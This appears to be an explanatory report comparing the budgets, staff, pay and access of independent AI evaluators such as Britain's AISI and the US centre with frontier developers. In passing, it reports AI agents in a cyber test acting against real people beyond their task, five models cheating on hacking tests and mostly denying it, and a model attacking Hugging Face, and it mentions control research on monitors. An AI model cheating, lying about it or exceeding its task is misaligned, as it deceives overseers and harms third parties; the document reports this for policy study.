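# Staffing, compute and expertise gaps between independent AI evaluators and frontier developers

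## Who tests frontier AI models, and what a binding decision on autonomy would ask of them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models and are known as frontier developers. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023, a small number of independent evaluators have tested the same models. These evaluators include government institutes and private organisations, and most of them can see a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

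In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, gave the usual reason for having independent evaluators: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." So far the evaluators mostly measure and report. It is much less clear whether one of them could hold binding authority (legal power to permit, set conditions on or forbid something) over how much AI systems may do without a person approving each step.

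### The evaluators

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on an earlier government taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research. It also works with Britain's national security agencies. The commentary site veda.ng interprets the new name as a shift away from alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and towards cyber attacks, biosecurity and national capability. That seems only partly right, since AISI still lists alignment among its research areas, along with controlling systems that may be misaligned.

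The American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The federal government then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), and by November 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

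NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the renamed centre almost word for word the same tasks as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced it as CAISI, with "AI" changed to "SI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, and studies foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that would fit poorly with a regulatory role if the centre were ever given one.

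The centre's condition in late 2026 is poor. According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report informally to a White House office. The claim about publishing needs qualifying, because NIST lists draft guidance that the centre issued under its new name, on measuring "uplift" (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it), and an entry on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August. But the list's 2026 assessments of named models concern Chinese systems, so it doesn't include the centre's view of any new American model.

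The EU AI Office has kept one name throughout. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024 and placed the Office inside one of the Commission's own departments. Its staff develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models, watch over compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and investigate possible breaches. Under the founding decision the Office assists "in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". The technical staff evaluate, in other words, and the Commission, which is a political body, decides. These powers are new in practice: Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. (GPAI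 is the Act's shorthand for general-purpose AI.)

Several other countries have institutes, most of them small. Japan and Singapore set theirs up in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. Canada, France, South Korea, Kenya and Australia joined the same international network, which first met in San Francisco in late 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. veda.ng calls the rest of the network, "with a few exceptions, a letterhead". In May and June 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart and a joint statement with Germany, but neither sets up a testing team.

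The best-known evaluators outside government are METR and Apollo Research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) started in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center in California and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It specialises in measuring how long and difficult a task a model can finish by itself, and it reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research started in London in 2023 and is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts Apollo among a growing British industry of firms paid to check AI systems.

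### One evaluation from start to finish

Pre-deployment testing examines a model before its release, for example to measure how well it could attack computer networks. The evaluator and developer first make an access agreement, which specifies which model the evaluator gets, for how long, through what connection, and what the evaluator may publish afterwards. The model is often a checkpoint, a version saved during training, and may differ from the version the public later uses. The testing window opens when the evaluator first has working access and closes with the release or whatever other decision the test should inform.

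Next the team builds a target for the model to attack, typically a small practice network containing a file that the model can reach only by breaking in. The team gives the model tools, such as a command line, and software that returns the result of each command so that the model can choose the next one. A model working in a loop like this is called an agent. To interpret the scores, the team may also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of skilled people on the same task. For example, the AI Security Institute compares models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology.

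More realistic tests are also more dangerous. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one such test had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes made before most testing resumed about two months later: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how staff design the tests.

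The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability. Staff try different prompts, give the model better tools, and let it think and act for longer. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, the results improved as the institute gave the model more computing power, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than an upper bound. If a model fails, it may be weak, or the evaluator may have run out of computing time or ideas, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

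The team runs each task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Other staff may be red-teaming the model at the same time, attacking it to find its weaknesses before others do. For example, they may look for a phrasing that gets it to help with something it should refuse.

After the runs, people have to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI looked for cheating by five leading models during its hacking tests and found that all five cheated. When the testers asked about it, most of the models denied it or avoided admitting it. Asking the model is evidently no substitute for reading the transcript, which can be very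 long when a run lasts many hours.

The evaluator then writes a report, usually for the developer and the government first, with a public version if the agreement allows one. A careful report gives the test conditions along with the result. In the Mythos case, AISI stressed that it had given the model explicit instructions and the access it needed. The test therefore showed what the model can do when someone directs it at a target, but not what it would do if left alone with a company's network.

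The last step is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The developer writes the card and normally chooses how much of the outside evaluator's work to include. Labs "still ship on their own calendar," according to veda.ng, and nothing in this sequence obliges them to wait for the evaluator's report or act on it.

### Publishing, advising and deciding

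An evaluator can publish what it finds and leave others to react. It can advise, which means giving its judgement to a developer or a government that then makes the choice. Or it can decide. One body may do all of these: the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public, and also sets the standards that cars must meet. In AI the roles mostly lie apart. This is how they stood in early December 2026:

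| Evaluator | Role now |
|---|---|
| AISI | Publishes findings and advises governments and developers; decides nothing |
| CAISSI | Advises government and developers, publishes some findings; decides nothing |
| EU AI Office | Evaluates, investigates and prepares decisions that the European Commission can enforce |
| Other national institutes | Publish and advise, on a small scale |
| METR | Publishes findings and advises developers |
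| Apollo Research | Publishes findings and advises developers |

The events of 30 November 2026 showed the difference between advising and deciding. AISI had briefed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks, and it published the briefing letter at his request. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham then asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation. Britain may still go further. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the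 government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Deciding is harder than advising, even on the same evidence. An adviser can report that the results are inconclusive, but a body with binding authority still has to grant or refuse a permit by some date. It has to defend that decision against a company with good lawyers and better data than its own. If it attaches conditions, it has to check that the developer keeps them.

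### What "more autonomy" means

Autonomy here means what an AI system is permitted to do without a person approving each step. It covers how long the system runs and what it can access and change. AISI uses the same word for a capability. Its autonomy tests measure whether a model could speed up AI research or copy itself onto other computers, along with the simpler skills that lead up to these. Permission and capability are related, but people can give a very capable model little autonomy or a fairly weak one far too much.

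A company that runs a payment service might at first have a coding agent propose one change at a time, with an engineer reading and approving each. Later, the agent might work through a whole task before the company reviews the result at the end of the day. Eventually, it might run for three days at a stretch, with passwords to the live system, and put its own changes into service. The model may be the same at every stage, but a mistake can do more damage before anyone sees it.

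A binding decision on that last step could permit it, forbid it, or allow it on conditions, such as requiring the agent to work on a copy of the live system or a person to approve any change to customer records. To choose sensibly, the deciding body needs to know the worst the agent could do, how often it goes wrong over long stretches of work, and whether people would notice in time to undo the damage.

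The second of these is expensive to find out. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something harmful once every thousand hours on average. The chance of at least one harmful act in a three-day run is then about 7%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than that, an evaluator would have to observe about 3,000 hours of work, or 42 three-day runs, without a harmful act. The evaluator can save time by paying for more computing power and doing the runs in parallel, but somebody still has to check the transcripts. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in real use, which is doubtful because some models cheat on tests and then deny it.

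Many decisions of this kind arise inside the developer, before any release. A company can use a new model on its own code and training runs months before releasing it. Burnham's office described a moment, possibly close, at which developing AI "could involve little or no human at all". If a regulator's power began only at release, the developer would already have made the most important grant of autonomy. AISI has some view of this stage, since it reports privileged access to how companies develop their models and supports their safety decisions, but it is there as an adviser, at the companies' invitation.

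### Five questions to ask of an evaluator

Whether a given body could make such decisions depends on the answers to five questions. One bad answer is enough to undermine the decision, because good answers to the others cannot make up for it. For example, a large budget does not help a team that gets the model two days before release.

1. Does it have enough money and staff? A single test ties up a team for a while. A standing power over autonomy means having people ready for every frontier developer at once, and for the follow-up checks.
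2. Does it have enough expertise? Its staff must be able to tell a weak model from weak elicitation, and to argue with the developer's engineers about which one they are looking at.
3. Does it have enough compute and secure facilities? Long runs in large numbers use a lot of computing power, and the August incident at AISI showed what an insufficiently closed test environment can let out.
4. Does it have enough time between first working access and the decision? This includes time to read the transcripts and repeat the runs that look wrong.
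5. Does it have access that nobody can withdraw? In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked developers to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal means of objecting, and it took 17 days for access to return.

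## Comparing budgets and headcounts

Two news reports from 2026 compared the funding of the same two institutes and reached quite different ratios, although money and staff should be the easiest of the five to check because governments publish their budgets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the funding of Britain's AISI at "almost six times" that of its American counterpart. In November, an Associated Press report on ABC News put it at about eight times. Both reports used sound figures. The ratios differ mainly because the reports treated a loan differently, which is one way such comparisons go wrong.

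### Six times or eight times?

The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $88.6 million. This uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in late October 2026.

On the American side, Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ran from October 2025 to September 2026. CAISI, as the centre then was, also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving government technology. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Half of it belongs to each year, so CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. The two ratios are then:

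- with the loan, $88.6 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9
- without the loan, $88.6 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 8.9

The top line is Transformer's "almost six". The bottom line is nearer nine than eight, so the loan explains slightly more than the whole disagreement. Rounding or an old exchange rate could easily account for the gap between eight and nine. A ratio of one-eighth would imply a British budget of about $80 million, which is £66 million at $1.21 to the pound, or £60 million at October's rate.

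Each ratio was reasonable when published. Transformer's covered fiscal 2026, when the centre had both sources of money. The Associated Press story appeared five weeks into fiscal 2027, after the two-year loan had ended. For December 2026, "nearly nine times" is the better figure, not counting the new British money announced in October.

There is also a case for excluding the loan. IFP notes that it predates CAISI's current tasks and had the narrower purpose of helping federal agencies test AI systems and adopt them safely. IFP counts it anyway because the work overlaps. Including the loan is reasonable when estimating how much testing CAISI could do in 2026, but the resulting total is a poor guide to how many permanent staff the centre can afford.

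CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two fiscal years before 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its appropriations for all three years plus the whole loan total $40 million, less than half of what AISI gets in one year.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Budgets that cover several years need to be converted to yearly figures before comparison. Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its new institute C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is less than the American centre gets and far less than AISI's £66 million. Nonprofits are harder to compare because their income is irregular. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a programme that pools large donations, awarded METR about $17 million. This was more than CAISI's appropriation for that year, but METR couldn't count on receiving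 the same amount the next year.

An institute may also spend some of its budget on grants. AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million for outside researchers. If all of that came out of a single year's £66 million, AISI would have £51 million left for its own work, and the ratio to the American $10 million would fall from 8.9 to about 6.8. AISI doesn't say what period the grants cover, so the deduction for one year is probably smaller.

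Budget totals can be misleading, as with NIST, the parent of the American centre. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, reported that the fiscal 2026 deal raised NIST's scientific and technical research account by $392 million. However, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) breaks down the account and shows that funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The whole increase came from $405.3 million for projects chosen by members of Congress.

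American figures can also mislead because Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money. A centre with $100 million authorised and $10 million appropriated has only $10 million to spend. The appropriation itself may be a minimum or a maximum. The fiscal 2026 agreement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research as a whole but only "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, which could therefore receive less.

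People sometimes also adjust for the size of the country. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does to AISI. This seems too high. British public spending is around £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending around $7 trillion, which would put the equivalent nearer $350 million. A narrower definition of the British budget would raise that figure. The share of a budget shows how much priority a government gives the work, but the absolute sums matter more for whether an institute can do it, because a thorough test of a model costs about the same in London as in Washington.

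### Britain's extra £120 million

AISI's £66 million predates the October 2026 budget. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute for testing new systems, research and technical standards, without saying what period it covers. The £120 million is probably a total, because the government specified "£10 million per year" in the same announcement for studying AI's effect on jobs.

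AISI's annual budget depends heavily on how many years the new money covers. Spread over four years, the money would raise the budget to £96 million a year, and over three years to £106 million. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, it would have £186 million for that year and then drop back. Its budget would be about 13 times the American centre's $10 million if the money covers four years, and briefly 25 times if it covers only one.

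A lump sum suits some expenses, such as a building or a new set of tests, better than others. IFP argues that test suites can run for many years once built, which would let an institute hire heavily at the start and move people to other work later. I expect this to be true of the software around a test more than of the tasks themselves, since a task that every new model passes no longer measures anything.

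*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total package at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, so AISI's share is about a sixth. Much of the rest funds related work outside AISI. HM Treasury lists £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. It also lists £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Adding these to AISI's budget would make Britain's testing capacity look several times larger than it is.

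### Washington's attempts to find more money

CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million, although everyone who has spoken publicly about it seems to want it to be bigger, including the White House's science adviser and OpenAI. The current figure comes from the spending act that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

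The president's request for fiscal 2027 would have raised the budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to IFP, with the additional $16 million going to rapid testing of frontier models, evaluation of Chinese models and tracking of AI progress. Gates and Szakal, who work in NIST's budget and planning offices, put the request at $28 million. The White House settled on the figure before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models whose hacking skills alarmed Washington in the spring.

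The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, CAISI's parent institution, by nearly 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House bill would set it at $725.4 million. CAISI would therefore be asking for the largest increase in its history while NIST was cutting almost everywhere else. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the committee advanced the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May.

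A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the centre a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the president had requested for 2027. Transformer traces the figure to a House rule that stops a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

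Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a wider draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, includes the same sum, but it stalled because it would override many state AI laws. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, promised to "get that number right" later, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger figure.

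The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, a less noticed provision that could matter just as much. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that as well. If the cap stays and turns out to be low, a larger appropriation would pay for contractors and computing time, but few more of the people who design the tests.

CAISI's funding came up again at a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Obernolte said the true need was nearer $100 million a year. IFP's estimate of the cost of carrying out all of the centre's assigned tasks is similar, at $84 million.

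None of this had produced new money by early December. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full budget, and the stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST within an $81.1 billion bill, but the House and Senate still have to agree on one version. Obernolte's bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January.

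Stopgap funding normally continues the previous year's rate of spending, which for this centre means $10 million a year and no loan. Almost everyone involved said over the past year that the centre should have more money, but it has entered fiscal 2027 with about a third less than it had in fiscal 2026.

The comparison with Britain would change a good deal if one of the proposals passed. AISI's £66 million would be about 4.4 times an American budget of $20 million, or 3.2 times one of $28 million. Only the $100 million proposal would put the American centre ahead, and Britain's extra £120 million might well reverse that.

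IFP also lists ways to pay for the centre without waiting for Congress. NIST could move money from other programmes, the Commerce Department could use a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could buy evaluations or lend staff. Congress could also create a NIST foundation to accept money from companies and charities. IFP wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships, and appropriations to keep covering the core work. Keeping that division would be wise if the centre ever got the power to refuse a company permission, since the same company could be a donor.

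### Counting people

Headcounts are less reliable than budgets. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, while a figure of about 200 for the whole institute, reportedly from its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has circulated since early 2026. Both figures can be right because AISI also has policy, strategy and operations teams, but comparing one institute's technical staff with another's total staff can introduce an error of a factor of two.

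Transformer reports that AISI had "more than three times" CAISI's staff, but it is unclear whether this refers to total or technical staff. CAISI had fewer than 67 people if the comparison uses AISI's total of 200, or fewer than about 33 if it uses AISI's roughly 100 technical staff.

The budget allows a rough check on the headcount. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and $10 million for 29, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. The centre may also have staff on loan who cost it little. An estimate more exact than "a few dozen" would be hard to justify. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had been losing people.

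The EU AI Office's total headcount overstates its capacity to evaluate models. When the European Commission set out the Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. The Office also promotes AI research and adoption in Europe, and only some of its staff test models or could question a developer's engineers about a test. But counting only technical staff would leave out enforcement lawyers, whom the Office would need from the first day of a dispute, while an institute that only advises has little need for them.

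### Against the developers

The budgets of AISI and the American centre are both small compared with those of the developers. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, or about $37 million a day. AISI's yearly budget would have covered less than two and a half days of that spending, and the American centre's $10 million would have covered six and a half hours.

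More recently, under the October package in Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support the new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The maximum is three times what AISI gets in a year. Credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the total could be much lower than £200 million, but it is still striking that two developers could offer one laboratory that much.

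Google DeepMind is harder to compare because it is part of Alphabet. Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, but that covered search, phones and self-driving cars as well as AI models. The ratio of that total to AISI's budget would therefore be a poor measure of the gap between AISI and Google DeepMind.

| Body | Yearly money | Multiple of CAISSI's $10m | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
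| CAISSI | $10m, or about $15m in fiscal 2026 with the loan | 1, or 1.5 with the loan | A few dozen, inferred from its budget |
| AISI | £66m (about $89m), before the extra £120m | 8.9 | More than 100 technical, about 200 in all |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | – | More than 140 planned in 2024, many of them not technical |
| OpenAI | About $13.4bn on research and development, at the rate of early 2025 | About 1,340 | Several thousand |

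The bottom row overstates the evaluator's disadvantage. Developers spend much of their research budgets on training models and on the experiments that lead up to training, but an evaluator doesn't have to train a frontier model to test one. A fairer comparison is between the evaluator's technical staff and the developer's staff who do the same work, meaning those who run dangerous-capability tests, red-team the models and write the system card.

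That comparison also needs care, because developers' safety teams often include researchers who train models to behave better rather than test them. A company's testers work on one family of models, while a government institute has to cover several companies. AISI has at least 100 technical staff and lists seven examples of its research areas, including cyber misuse, control and autonomy. If it divided 100 people evenly among those areas, each would have about 14. Dividing them again among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would leave fewer than five people per area for each developer. The same division would leave the American centre, which has 29 to 43 people, with one or two. AISI surely doesn't divide its staff so evenly, but the calculation gives a sense of how few people are available for each area and developer.

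Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 20 people testing its own models for dangerous autonomy. That is four times AISI's five, whereas OpenAI's research spending is about 150 times AISI's whole budget. A government could close that staffing gap. Hiring 15 more people to test each of three developers' models would cost about $16 million a year at IFP's rate, roughly the increase the White House requested for CAISI.

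Even if the two teams were the same size, the company's testers would have more access to the model and the people who built it. When they get a strange result, they can ask the engineers who trained the model, look at earlier checkpoints and rerun the test on the company's own machines. The institute's five people have to email the company and wait for an answer.

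## Pay, hiring and expertise

A government could afford a few dozen more testers without much trouble. Recruiting good ones is harder, because a frontier developer will offer many of them about twice the salary, plus shares.

### What the jobs pay

*Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 AI Security Institute (AISI) job advertisement for people to attack models' safeguards, lists AISI's technical salaries as £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is ordinary civil-service base pay and the rest is a "technical allowance". AISI also makes pension contributions of 28.97% of base pay, excluding the allowance.

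These totals have hardly moved since April 2024, when the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, offered £105,000 to £135,000 for levels 5 and 6, the same range as now. Inflation has probably reduced their value by around 7% since then. The government has raised the base salary and cut the allowance by the same amount, so staff get a slightly better pension but the same total pay. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of a 2025 advertisement, lists a level 6 base of £68,770, and the base is now £74,605.

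This is generous by British public-sector standards. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for senior research associates in August at £57,000 to £58,482. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that the official in charge of the government's AI and emerging technology division would earn at most £174,000.

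The General Schedule, the ordinary American federal pay scale, stopped at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. AISI's maximum of £145,000 is almost the same, at about $194,000. When IFP estimated what the American centre should cost, it used the federal maximum as the midpoint salary for technical staff, which implies that many of them would earn more than the ordinary scale allows.

| Employer and post | Yearly salary | Shares |
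|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff, 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$194,000) | None |
| US government, top of the General Schedule, 2025 | $195,200 | None |
| METR, research staff, 2025 | Roughly $250,000–$450,000 | None |
| Anthropic, research engineers in San Francisco, 2025 | From a little over $300,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness, December 2025 | $555,000 | Yes |

OpenAI's head of preparedness runs the company's own tests for dangerous abilities, so the job is similar to a senior evaluator's. METR's salaries overlap with the developers', which shows that low pay is more a problem for governments than for independent evaluators in general. But METR is a nonprofit, so it cannot offer employees shares.

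Stock awards at a frontier developer can be worth more than the salary. At the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards probably pull the average above what a typical engineer gets.

### Four years at AISI or at a developer

Suppose a mid-career researcher has two offers. AISI offers £110,000 a year, the middle of its fifth pay level. A developer in San Francisco offers $350,000 a year plus $1.2 million in shares, vesting equally over four years. The developer's offer is assumed, but its share grant is only a fifth of what OpenAI's reported average stock compensation would total over the same period.

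| Over four years, before tax | AISI | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $590,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Employer's pension contributions | $96,000 | Not counted |
| Shares, at their value when offered | – | $1,200,000 |

The researcher gives up about $1.9 million by choosing AISI, made up of about $715,000 in salary and pension and $1.2 million in shares. The loss would be $715,000 if the shares became worthless and $4.3 million if they tripled in value. A developer's London office would probably pay less than its San Francisco office, and San Francisco rents would offset some of the difference.

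Someone at the top of the General Schedule would give up about $620,000 in salary over the same four years, as well as the shares, while a METR researcher paid $350,000 would give up only the shares.

Britain could match the salary quite cheaply. Paying 100 technical staff $200,000 more each would cost $20 million a year, a bit under a quarter of AISI's £66 million. Politics is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since a mid-career researcher would then earn about £260,000, 50% more than the director general for AI. Money would be the problem for the American centre, where raising 30 people's pay from $195,200 to $350,000 would cost $4.6 million, nearly half of its $10 million appropriation.

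Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Irving, who had previously led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because he thought better coordination on AI was important and under-resourced.

Low pay may even select for people who care about the work. This argument is reasonable for an institute with about 100 technical staff. It is weaker for a regulator that might need several times as many and would have to keep replacing them, because a limited number of qualified people are willing to forgo $1.9 million.

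### Ways round civil-service rules

Frontier AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Governments hire more slowly, partly because they have to show that they hire fairly.

British civil servants normally get their posts through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, can legally make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them, and it has defined ten categories of exception. After AISI asked for help in 2024, the Commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI fill a small number of posts of an agreed type without open competition. Candidates still had to go through several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on the appointments. The pilot went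 well enough that the Commission raised the allowance for AISI's department and offered the arrangement to other organisations.

These appointments are often temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing with a 24-month approval, and the April 2024 advertisement offered 12 to 24 months. Two years is long enough to build a set of tests but short for a body with binding authority, because the official who judged the evidence could leave before a company's appeal reached court. If all 100 technical staff were on two-year terms, AISI would have to renew or replace about 50 of them every year. The real number is surely lower, but a regulator would want most of its case staff in permanent posts.

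Security vetting also causes delays. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. But the common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, so a researcher arriving from California could start attacking safeguards fairly soon, but might wait two years to see secret intelligence about the people who misuse models.

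In the United States, IFP points to two ways of paying senior researchers more than the General Schedule allows. NIST can create senior scientific and technical posts (ST and SL), though their pay could not exceed $225,700 in 2025, only 16% above the General Schedule maximum. It can also use the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring process. Congress gave bank supervisors their own pay scales but has done nothing similar for AI testers.

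The centre can also borrow staff from outside the federal government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not companies, to lend staff to a federal agency for a limited time. METR might therefore be able to lend the centre a researcher, but Anthropic could not. IFP reasonably regards borrowing as piecemeal, since borrowed staff eventually return to their employers.

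### What money can buy

An evaluator needs staff with general machine-learning skills, who can build experiments on models, write the software around a test and tell a real effect from noise. Many employers compete for these people, but an institute can hire them if it pays close to the market rate or makes up the difference with interesting work.

An evaluator also needs people who understand the hazard, such as how intruders move through a network or how a laboratory grows a virus. Without them, it can't write realistic tasks or judge whether a model's instructions would work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for such a person in *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*. These experts usually cost less to hire, because most virologists aren't offered $1.2 million in shares elsewhere.

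Governments have an advantage in expertise on hazards because some of that knowledge is secret. IFP expects the American centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. IFP assigns few people to general tests of ability because companies already do those well. This seems a sensible use of a small staff.

Knowledge of how a particular developer trains and runs its models is much harder to hire for. It includes what the training rewarded, how the checkpoint under test differs from the final model, what the company's monitors flag and how often anyone reads the alerts. If an agent refuses to delete a customer database during a test, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter that the company can switch off for trusted customers, and the transcript could look the same either way. Anyone deciding whether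 to let the agent run for three days with passwords to a live system needs to know which one caused the refusal.

Hiring a developer's former staff helps, but what they know goes out of date. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer identified in mid-2026 as the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He left in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. His research skill has kept its value far better than his knowledge of OpenAI's training runs. People who left more recently know more, but confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing it. Evaluators can keep this kind of knowledge current only if they have continuing access.

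In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he expected most technical safety research to fit better inside a developer. He now calls this "a bad take". He thinks access matters less than he had assumed and that outsiders can do far more. Some work still goes more smoothly inside a company, such as research that needs full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the most capable models.

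That is persuasive for research, where outsiders can choose questions that don't require a company's secrets, but a regulator has to rule on a particular model with the safeguards the company actually uses.

When AISI began its research on AI control, no developer had safeguards against misaligned systems in place, so AISI's researchers invented defences and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors of this kind, so AISI can no longer rely on invented defences to find out how well the companies' real ones work.

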